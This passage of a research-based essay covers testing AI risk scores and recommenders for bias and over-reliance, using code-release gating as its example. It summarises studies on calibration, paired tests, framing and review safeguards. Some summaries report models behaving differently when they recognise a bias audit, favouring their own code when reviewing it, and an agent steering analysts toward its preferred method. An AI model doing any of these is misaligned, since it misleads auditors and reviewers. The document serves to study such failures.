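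The missing outcomes can leave a company knowing very little. Suppose a model flags 1,000 changes, engineers release 400 of them after giving a reason, and 12 of those cause incidents. Nobody releases the other 600. The share of flagged changes that are harmful could then lie anywhere between two extremes:

- if none of the 600 would have failed: 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%
- if all of them would have failed: 612 / 1,000 = 61.2%

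Assuming that the 600 are like the 400 gives an estimate of 3%. That is probably too low, because engineers are likely to have released the changes they felt sure about. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses the same problem for the average loss in the worst cases. It shows how to calculate the range in which that average could lie, given the available outcomes, and how much revealing more outcomes would narrow the range.

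Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the naive approach is to calculate a disparity only from accepted cases. A company can always measure the share of each team's changes that the gate blocks, but this doesn't show whether the blocks were justified.

Retraining can turn these gaps into a feedback loop. If reviewers take extra care over flagged changes and fix the faults before release, such changes will look safe in the records. The next model may then stop flagging them, and they will no longer get the care that made them safe. The loop can also raise scores, because managers may watch a high-scoring team more closely and find more of its small faults. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model learns only from cases it accepted. Those cases all turn out well,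 so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, regardless of what would have happened to the cases it rejected.

### Comparing outcomes in the same score band

A score is calibrated if changes with a predicted risk of 1% cause incidents about 1% of the time. To test calibration by group, a company sorts past changes into score bands and compares the groups' incident rates within each band. If one team's changes cause incidents more often than another's at the same score, that score represents a different level of risk for each team.

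Suppose that in one band, 2 of 1,000 changes from team A caused incidents, compared with 8 of 1,000 from team B. Team B's rate is four times as high, but the difference could be chance. If the teams were equally risky, each of the ten incidents would be equally likely to come from either team, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is:

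2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

That is above the usual limit of 0.05. The ten incidents are consistent with team B being anything from slightly safer than team A to almost 40 times as risky.

If the same rates continued for 5,000 changes from each team, team A would have 10 incidents and team B would have 40. Equally risky teams would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in 100,000 comparisons, so chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation. Team B's changes would probably be between two and nine times as risky as team A's.

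To have an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold difference at these rates, the company would need about 2,500 changes from each team in that band. A small team might take years to make that many, and by then its members and its code would have changed. The company could instead pool data from neighbouring score bands or similar teams, although this might hide a problem that affects only one of them. Another option is to count reverted changes as well as incidents. Comparing many teams can also produce false alarms. Among 20 equally risky teams there are 190 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could wrongly find a difference in as many as nine or ten of them.

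A calibration test can't show why two teams differ. Team B might write riskier code than the score suggests, or it might just report more of its incidents. The test also misses any bias that affects the labels and the score equally. The score would pass for the team that reported three of its 10 faults, because the model would predict a rate of 0.3% and the recorded rate would match.

### Why equal error rates usually conflict with calibration

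Another test compares a score's errors across groups. For each team, the company counts the harmless changes that the model flagged and the harmful changes that it missed. This shows which teams the errors hurt most, which a calibration test doesn't. In the invented example below, one in 10 flagged changes and one in 100 changes rated low-risk is harmful, whichever team made them.

| | Team A | Team B |
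|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes | 100, of which 10 are harmful | 500, of which 50 are harmful |
| Low-risk changes | 900, of which 9 are harmful | 500, of which 5 are harmful |
| Harmless changes wrongly flagged | 90 of 981 (9%) | 450 of 945 (48%) |
| Harmful changes missed | 9 of 19 (47%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, yet an engineer in team B is five times as likely as one in team A to have a harmless change flagged. The model also misses almost half of team A's harmful changes, which affects the users of that team's software. These gaps arise because team B makes more changes of the risky kind. The company could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each team, but a "low risk" label would then mean something different for each team.

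Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered a stricter version of equal error rates, in which harmful cases must have the same average score in both groups, and so must harmless ones. A short calculation shows the problem. Let *p* be a team's base rate, *h* the average score of its harmful changes and *s* the average score of its harmless ones. If the score is calibrated, the team's overall average score must equal its base rate:

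p × h + (1 − p) × s = p

Rearranging gives:

p = s / (1 + s − h)

If *h* and *s* are the same for both teams, this equation gives them the same base rate. For example, if *h* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.02, the base rate has to be 2.4%. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every harmful change a score of 1 and every harmless change a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the conditions conflict unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to people's risk estimates as well as software's.

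A company therefore has to choose which property matters more. Calibration seems the better requirement for a score that reviewers read, because they need a label to mean the same thing every time. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also treats calibration as central, and shows that a score can be calibrated for each group and still rank harmful cases above harmless ones equally well in each. A company could require both calibration and equally good ranking, and publish the error rates so that team B could at least see why reviewers stop so many of its changes.

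Error rates have the same limitations as calibration. They depend on reported incidents, and a company can't calculate them properly without knowing what would have happened to the changes it blocked.

### Swapping the name on a case

Language models can also change their answers because of details that should make no difference. An organisation can test for this without waiting for incidents by changing one such detail and asking again.

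Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applicants. The two applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Fourteen models decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Only the pairs that received different answers give evidence of bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

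(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named applicants. The result for one model therefore does not reliably predict the result for its replacement.

A company could test a change-risk model by submitting the same diff under the names of different engineers or teams. It would need many pairs, because at GPT-3.5-turbo's rates, 200 pairs would produce about eight differences in one direction and four in the other, which could easily be chance. But the company can create thousands of pairs in a day, while collecting enough incidents might take years.

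Paired tests can miss bias if the model recognises them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between racial groups. But when the models ranked identical applications side by side, they gave them tied ranks every time, and when asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The study therefore also mixed in applications of varying quality, so that no single request looked like a test.

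They also planted known biases to see how small a bias their method could find. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the smaller result could have been chance. Without a check like this, a company that finds no bias can't tell whether there is none or its test was too weak. A paired test also misses bias from features that stand in for the author's name, such as folder names and coding style, because they stay the same when the author of a diff is changed.

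### Swapping the order of the options

The order of the options can also affect a recommendation. To test for this, a team can ask a model whether to "release or hold" a change, then ask again with "hold or release". In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer in multiple-choice questions to each of the four positions in turn. The table shows how much each model's accuracy varied between its best and worst positions.

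| Model and conditions | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with five worked examples | 56.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4, answering directly | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4, asked to think step by step | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, asked to think step by step, in English | 3.6 points |
| GPT-5.2, asked to think step by step, in Chinese | 20.8 points |

Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected by order. However, these questions all had a right answer, and order might matter more when a release decision is close, because the model has less reason to prefer either option. Order can also affect how models rank lists. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 ranking positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured.

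A model may also choose the option labelled "A" more often wherever it appears, so a thorough test swaps the labels separately from the positions. *GYROval* (2026) reports that such biases vary between models, and that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text. If the two orders produce different recommendations, a company can send the change to a person. The test can't detect a model that favours "release" in either position.

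### Rewording the question and repeating it

A company can test for framing effects by stating the same fact in two ways, such as "an 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of not succeeding". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test on seven models, using 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In a release system, though, an "uncertain" answer might determine whether a person looks at the proposed change.

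Some of this could have been random, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To check, Zhang and colleagues repeated identical questions to three of the models. The answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it wasn't, so most of the effect came from the wording. Repeated runs are a useful baseline for any test that changes a detail, but by themselves they measure only how stable an answer is, so they can't reveal a consistent bias. The farm trial's agent, for instance, usually made the same choices even when nobody had assigned it any preferences.

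Stating both probabilities in every question reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out the other probability and allow for it reduced the changes only to 22.8%. A company could therefore put "99.8% safe, 0.2% harmful" in every request, which would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better.

Framing can have a much larger effect when a model has little information. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), six models chose between a certain result and a gamble. They chose the certain result 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question described losses instead of gains. Letting them read two short cards about the options reduced this gap for every model, though the change in the prompt's format may explain part of the reduction. With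 four cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose again to 66 points, compared with 60 with no cards.

Chandramouli and Gernand cite research in which reasoning models were insensitive to framing, but that may depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that wording changed the recommendation of one of the models they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, in 21.6% of cases, even though it writes out its reasoning.

### Asking a model to judge its own work

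AI tools now write and review many code changes, so a model may judge its own code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models on tasks that included approving code changes. The models often rated the same output more favourably when the conversation implied that they had produced it. The effect was strongest for work they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. Tests that use stored examples from other sources will therefore often underestimate this bias.

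*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models tended to keep an earlier answer when it was shown to them as their own. This tendency disappeared when researchers attributed the answer to another model. Models then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

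To test whether a reviewing model favors its own code, a company can have it write some changes, then review them twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that doesn't mention who wrote them. If it approves more of them in the same conversation, the company should always start a new conversation for reviews. This test won't find faults that the model overlooks no matter who wrote the code.

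### Recalculating under other reasonable assumptions

Some bias comes from defensible choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The developers of a risk model might count only major incidents or also include reverted changes, use one year of records or three, and treat unreported faults as safe or leave doubtful cases out. Three choices with two options each produce eight models. A company can build all eight and count how many label a change low risk. If all eight do, the label doesn't depend on those choices. If only five do, it does, and the reviewer should know that.

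A small choice in how a model is trained can change many people's scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which applicants a selective US university would admit. The models differed only in whether their training data covered one year of applications or two, and they were about equally accurate. Yet they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. The models disagreed most often in the middle of the scale, where decisions were least certain.

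Recalculation can't reveal a problem that all the versions share. If all eight models learn from reported incidents, they will all be wrong about a team that rarely reports them. The number of versions also grows quickly, since ten two-way choices produce 1,024. If six of the eight models rate a change as safe, that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that it is, because some assumptions may be much more reasonable than others.

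Comparing the score with an independent model's score tests more of the design. The second model should come from different developers and, if possible, learn from a different record of failures, such as automatic monitoring instead of incident reports. The company runs both models on the same changes and looks for patterns in their disagreements. If the first model consistently rates one team's changes as riskier than the second does, the company should examine a sample of those changes. The comparison can't show which model is right, and agreement is only weak evidence that the score is unbiased if both models learned from the same records.

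### Releasing a random sample of flagged changes

In a non-critical system, a company can let through some of the changes its gate would block and see how they turn out. Stripe, a payments company, has used this approach to check its fraud model, because blocking a payment prevents anyone from learning whether it was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to live decisions, which lets engineers evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one.

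Random selection matters because engineers who choose which changes to release will probably choose the safest. The chance of release can vary between changes, as long as the company records it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 changes. The company releases a random 20% of the 500 with lower scores and a random 5% of the 500 with higher scores, each to a small canary group with a quick rollback ready. Each released change then represents five flagged changes in the lower-scoring half or 20 in the higher-scoring half.

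| Flagged changes | Chance of release | Released | Incidents | Estimated harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with lower scores | 20% | 100 | 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 500 with higher scores | 5% | 25 | 1 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| All 1,000 | | 125 | 3 | 30 |

An estimated 3% of flagged changes are harmful. Dividing three incidents by 125 releases would give 2.4%, which is too low because the sample includes a larger share of the safer changes. One incident more or fewer among the higher-scoring changes would move the estimated number of harmful changes by 20, so the company would need to continue these releases for some time before relying on the estimate. It could then repeat the calibration test for each team without selective labels distorting the results.

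If each incident wastes ten hours of staff time, this trial would waste about 30 hours. That could be reasonable for learning whether the gate is blocking hundreds of harmless changes. A court couldn't use the same reasoning to release randomly chosen defendants. Even a company should exclude changes that it can't fully reverse, such as those that send emails or affect a login service shared with payroll.

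The company also has to wait for faults to appear. In a talk transcribed by InfoQ, a speaker from Stripe explains that cardholders may take two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. Engineers training a model at the end of December would therefore leave out payments made after October. A trial can also miss harm that nobody measures, such as the errors that affected only screen-reader users in the canary example.

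Releasing flagged changes reveals false alarms but not faults in the changes that the model labels low risk. The company already releases those low-risk changes, so it can inspect a random sample of them for problems that nobody reported.

### Hiding the score from some reviewers

A biased score does little harm if reviewers ignore it. To measure its influence, a company can calculate the score for every change but show it to reviewers for only a random half. If reviewers approve "low risk" changes more often when they can see the score, the score caused the difference. Kurup and colleagues say that Prime Video plans a similar test, in which it will first run its risk model in "shadow mode", without affecting releases, and then compare results with and without the model.

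This kind of trial is possible even when the stakes are high. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child-protection workers access to a risk score in some of 4,681 cases, chosen at random. The workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. They investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, but chose different ones, and hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the group with the score. A company that compared only overall approval rates could miss an effect like this.

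Lee and colleagues measured influence by showing admissions officers a score from one of the two models, chosen at random for each applicant. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be random variation. But the true effect could be as large as 1.1 points, about a quarter of the usual chance of admission for those applicants.

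The score still had far less influence than the agent did in the farm trial. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, the university didn't use the score as a threshold, and nobody argued in its favour. An engineer who sees little besides the label would probably be easier to influence.

Hiding the score for half of the cases creates a problem if reviewers' behaviour changes as they get used to the score, because their decisions without it may change too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 trials dealt with such changes. It proposes measuring four separate effects, shown here with invented figures for the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch.

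| Reviewers | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the score | 50% |
| See it for the first time | 60% |
| Have used it for six months | 45% |
| Have used it for six months, then lose it | 40% |

- immediate effect: 60 − 50 = +10 points
- habituation effect: 45 − 60 = −15 points
- global effect, the sum of those two: 45 − 50 = −5 points
- skilling effect, on work without the score: 40 − 50 = −10 points

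If reviewers got used to the score even though they saw it for only half of their cases, a trial that randomised cases would compare 45% with the score to 40% without it. The score would appear to help by five points, but reviewers who had never had it would do five points better than those who use it.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising reviewers instead. Some always see the score, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it on staggered dates. This design measures all four effects but may need more reviewers than a small company has. A company with only a few reviewers could randomise cases during the first weeks, before habits form, and treat the result as the immediate effect.

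A hidden-score trial can produce results faster than a comparison of incidents, because reviewers make decisions every day. About 500 decisions in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in approvals from 93% to 97%, though the trial would need somewhat more if a few reviewers make most of the decisions.

The same data can show whether the score affects teams differently. Suppose that without the score, reviewers approve 95% of team A's changes and 94% of team B's. With it, they approve 97% and 88%. The score has widened the gap between the teams from one percentage point to nine. The company can check whether the extra refusals are justified by releasing a random sample of team B's refused changes to estimate how many would have failed.

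## Which safeguards improve the decisions people make

An organisation can measure how much a score influences reviewers by hiding it from some of them. It can test a safeguard similarly, by giving it to a random half of reviewers. A good safeguard makes people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject right advice more often. If a study reports only how often people reject wrong advice, general suspicion can look like better judgement.

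In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the reviewer followed wrong advice in 12 of the 20 cases where her first answer was right, and right advice in 20 of the 25 cases where her first answer was wrong. Suppose a safeguard makes her more sceptical, so that she follows wrong advice in only eight cases but right advice in only 15. Her over-reliance falls by a third, but she gets 72 decisions right instead of 73.

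Suspicion can waste more time in routine approvals, where most advice is right. Of the 9,000 changes that the model labelled low risk in the other example, 20 were harmful. A safeguard might lead reviewers to stop four more of the harmful changes, but also 1% more of the harmless ones, or about 90. If each delay to a harmless change wastes ten minutes and each fault wastes ten hours, the company loses 15 hours to save 40. If each delay wastes an hour, the company loses about 90 hours to save the same 40.

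### Answering before seeing the advice

Much of the interest in cognitive forcing goes back to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to answer before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often then than when the advice simply came with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

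A medical trial published in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers described the AI as 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0% in the last ten. A random half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. The others saw the AI's answer first.

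Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help overall. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants had to reject its advice to answer correctly. Those who answered first did so 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but the gap in the last block could be chance (p ≈ 0.09 in a simple comparison of the two averages). The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

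Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their first answers didn't become reliably less accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

These results may not carry over fully to release decisions. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they couldn't tell which problem confused people. An engineer who is unsure can also open the test log, whereas someone unsure about a heart sound can only play it again.

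Writing down a first view can also make people stubborn. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. An engineer who has just written "hold" might similarly stick to it despite good evidence against it.

Even so, first answers are useful to the organisation because they show what its reviewers would have decided alone. A hospital that had recorded them in this trial would have seen its doctors disagree with the AI more and more often, which would have been a reason to investigate the AI even though few doctors had noticed a problem.

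### Warnings and training

A warning takes much less effort than an extra answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings stop people from adopting an AI's bias. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which dark and light cells were nearly equal in number. After 60 samples, participants classified 25 more without the AI.

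In the first experiment, 175 students received one of two statements about the AI's accuracy or no statement. In the second, some of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|
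| Experiment 1: none | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |

The general warning clearly reduced errors. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and the difference between the two ways of stating the AI's accuracy could be due to chance. In both experiments, the information had no clear effect on how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

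Warned participants didn't make noticeably more mistakes where the AI was right, so the warnings appear to meet both conditions for a good safeguard. But people found most of those samples so easy that they hardly needed advice, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a warning would make people reject advice they needed. In a third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people without it, even though the warning gave some protection.

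Telling people how often a "low risk" label is wrong might even reassure them. In the earlier example, the label is wrong about once in 450 changes, and a label that is 99.8% correct gives people little reason to be vigilant. It may be more useful to tell the booking-tool engineer which faults the score doesn't cover, such as double-booked rooms, so that she knows what to check.

Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through written cases with optional advice from a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, as Bihorac (2026) explains in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors still scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy,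 compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

### Explanations that help people check

Explanations can help reviewers tell good advice from bad, or they can make all advice more persuasive. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people accepted an AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but that their decisions were no more accurate. Bihorac describes a 2023 result in which biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which areas of a chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

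In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 online participants to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time. On average, participants abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the AI made their decisions slightly worse.

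Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice. Overall, though, participants who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice, and Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can increase over-reliance.

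However, the researchers randomised only who saw the charts. They measured how transparent the AI felt in a survey after the task, when someone who had followed it throughout might have called it clear to justify having done so. The correlation between seeing the charts and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200. The study therefore suggests how explanations might backfire, but it doesn't show that these explanations did.

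Daish and colleagues tried warning people about an AI's racial bias with a chart, instead of giving reasons for the AI's answers. Forty-eight lay people decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came partly from real criminal records. They decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. The last column of the table shows the average gap that luck alone would produce for an unbiased person who was right 60% of the time.

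| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy between racial groups | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60% | 27 points | About 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 59% | 17 points | About 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but people made four times as many decisions with the charts as alone, and a small number of decisions can produce a large gap by chance. Someone who judges four candidates from each group can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points, without any prejudice. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the gaps they observed are still no larger than luck would produce.

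The charts didn't clearly reduce reliance either. Participants agreed with the AI 57% of the time with the charts and 59% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the version with charts harder to use.

Both studies' conclusions could be right, because people can treat two groups more equally while following just as much wrong advice. The content of the charts may also matter, since reasons for an answer can make an AI look competent, while evidence of bias gives people grounds to doubt it. But neither chart let people check a particular answer, unlike the drawn route that reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments.

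One test of the explanation beside a risk label is whether it helps the reviewer find a mistake faster than she could without it. "Low risk because the change only edits comments" passes because she can confirm it by glancing at the code, whereas "Low risk based on the content of the change" fails because it gives her nothing specific to check.

### An extra reviewer and a warning at Meta

Laboratory tasks can't show how a safeguard works among colleagues with deadlines. Paraspatki and colleagues tested one at Meta on 15,794 code changes, or diffs, that Meta's risk model ranked among the riskiest 5%. Software assigned an extra reviewer to a random half of them. The author saw a warning when trying to land one of these diffs if it was still high-risk and neither that reviewer nor another highly recommended one had approved it. The author could then seek approval, add a plan for a safe rollback,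 rework the diff until its score fell, or give a reason and land it anyway.

| Outcome over five weeks | Change compared with ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Diffs abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6.18% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Processing time | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No clear change |

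These are relative changes. For example, if authors normally abandoned 10% of such diffs, they would abandon about 11.3% under the new process. Paraspatki and colleagues take the increase as a sign that authors became more cautious. That is plausible, but some authors may have dropped good changes to avoid the trouble, or split a large diff into smaller ones that scored lower.

The fall in risk scores is also hard to interpret, because the score is the model's prediction and authors had a reason to lower it. The test plan is one of the model's inputs, so an author might lower the score by writing a better plan without fixing anything. Over time, authors could learn which edits lower the score. Paraspatki and colleagues did not report incidents as an outcome, and they acknowledge that the lower scores and livelier discussion may not fully translate into fewer incidents.

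The trial was probably large enough to detect a big effect on incidents. In Meta's 2024 test of its risk model, the riskiest 5% of diffs contained about 80 SEVs (serious incidents) among roughly 9,050 diffs. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 SEVs, enough to detect a fall of around 40%. Detecting a smaller fall would have required a longer trial.

Reading time rose by only 0.97%, even though each diff had an extra reviewer. That is about 17 seconds on a diff that would otherwise get 30 minutes of attention. The extra reviewer may have replaced someone else's reading, or may often have done very little. The small delay is good for Meta's engineers, but it is unclear how much scrutiny the process added.

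Engineers also complained that the software often chose the wrong reviewer. Meta therefore built a new recommender and compared it with the old one on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%. It trained the new recommender to favour people with these characteristics:

| What makes someone a good match | Weight |
|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the author's diffs | 35% |
| Experience with the files | 25% |
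| Comments on relevant diffs | 15% |
| Comments exchanged with the author | 10% |
| Reviews and approvals exchanged with the author | 10% |
| How recent the contact or activity was | 5% |

At least 55% of the new recommender's weighting therefore goes to a reviewer's closeness to the author. Close reviewers are likely to understand the change, and those the recommender chose made 9.94% more comments. They also approved 7.77% more diffs, which Meta counted as a success. But a close colleague may share the author's assumptions, or hesitate to block a change by someone who will soon review their code. Neither rejections nor final risk scores changed clearly, so the second trial doesn't show that the new reviewers found more faults.

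A company that wants an independent check could choose a reviewer who knows the files but hasn't worked on the change or recently exchanged approvals with its author. If a small team has nobody like that, the company could ask a close colleague to explain the code and someone else to approve it.

### Planted errors, logs, workload and practice

Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that any executive who counts human oversight as a safeguard should test it with planted errors and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Researchers have used planted errors to measure people's performance, including in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands and the trial with AI-trained doctors. Neither study compared reviewers who expected planted errors with those who didn't, so these two studies can't show whether planting errors makes people more careful.

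Planting known faults among the changes might keep reviewers attentive, because a reviewer who occasionally finds something has a reason to keep looking. At two minutes per change, someone who reviews only "low risk" changes meets a harmful one about every 15 hours. Adding 45 planted faults to the 9,000 changes would shorten the interval between faults to less than five hours. The company would have to tell reviewers about the practice, remove every planted fault before release, and avoid using the results to punish individuals. Otherwise, reviewers might focus on spotting the planted faults.

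Organizations could instead check real decisions after they are made. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. For ordinary software, a senior engineer could examine 50 approved changes a month without delaying any of them. This would find faults that nobody thought to plant, but collecting enough of them to calculate a reliable catch rate would take far longer than with planted errors.

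Override logs record when people reject a recommendation and why. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare organisations, recommends structured procedures for overriding AI to reduce automation bias. In its trial, Meta logged the reasons authors gave for bypassing its warning, but it introduced the log, the warning and the extra reviewer together, so nobody can separate their effects. Paraspatki and colleagues also warn that authors may give incomplete or strategic reasons.

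A log that covers only overrides can discourage them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An engineer faces nothing so serious, but she may still prefer a one-click approval to a written objection that her manager can quote later. Asking for a short reason for either decision would make the two choices equally easy and also leave a record of acceptances.

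Evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is indirect. In Anthropic's study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the researchers didn't set out to test a limit. An organisation could test one by randomly assigning some reviewers shorter sessions. Filtering out unimportant cases would also reduce the load. *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, which discusses fatigue among healthcare workers, describes the evidence for better scheduling as more established than the evidence for AI filtering. It warns that a badly adjusted filter could hide important information or give reviewers more to check.

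Practice without AI is meant to preserve skills, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice might do the same, though they didn't measure this. Vicente and Matute's results are a reason for caution about short breaks from the AI. Among participants who had no warning, errors on the biased samples fell from 29% to 19% after the AI was removed in the first experiment, but only from 30% to 28% in the second. On an occasional day without the AI, reviewers may therefore keep repeating its mistakes unless somebody tells them afterwards which of their decisions were right.

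### What the recommending model can do

An AI could make its recommendations easier to question by stating which way it leans, saying how uncertain it is, arguing both sides, or asking for the user's view before giving its own. These are easy to request in a prompt, but there is little direct evidence that they improve rollout decisions.

An agent that recommends a method would be more useful if it also said how the alternative changes the result. For example, it could say, "I would measure yield per hectare, which gives a gain of 5%. Yield per unit of cost is equally defensible and gives 1.9%." The analyst would then know that the choice of method could decide the recommendation. Stating a preference alone may not be enough. Analysts in the farm trial usually chose the agent's favoured method even though they could see the agent arguing for it.

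An AI's statement of uncertainty helps only if it is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident, which is sensible when that confidence is reliable but dangerous otherwise. A company can test the AI's stated confidence for calibration, as it would a risk score. It could also have the model name the fact that would most change its recommendation, so the reviewer has something specific to investigate.

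The farm trial's agent rarely argued both sides. An agent that did would correct this obvious weakness, but a model that prefers one option may argue better for it. To limit this, a company can request each case in a separate conversation and vary which one the reviewer reads first. Researchers could test the method by repeating the farm trial with some agents instructed to argue both sides. If the agent's preference then changed analysts' choices by much less than 72 percentage points, the method would be working.

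Asking users for their view before showing them the AI's seems to give little protection by itself, and its main benefit is the record it leaves of their initial view. Analysts in the farm trial often switched to the agent's view when it differed from their own, and answering first didn't help the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' trial.

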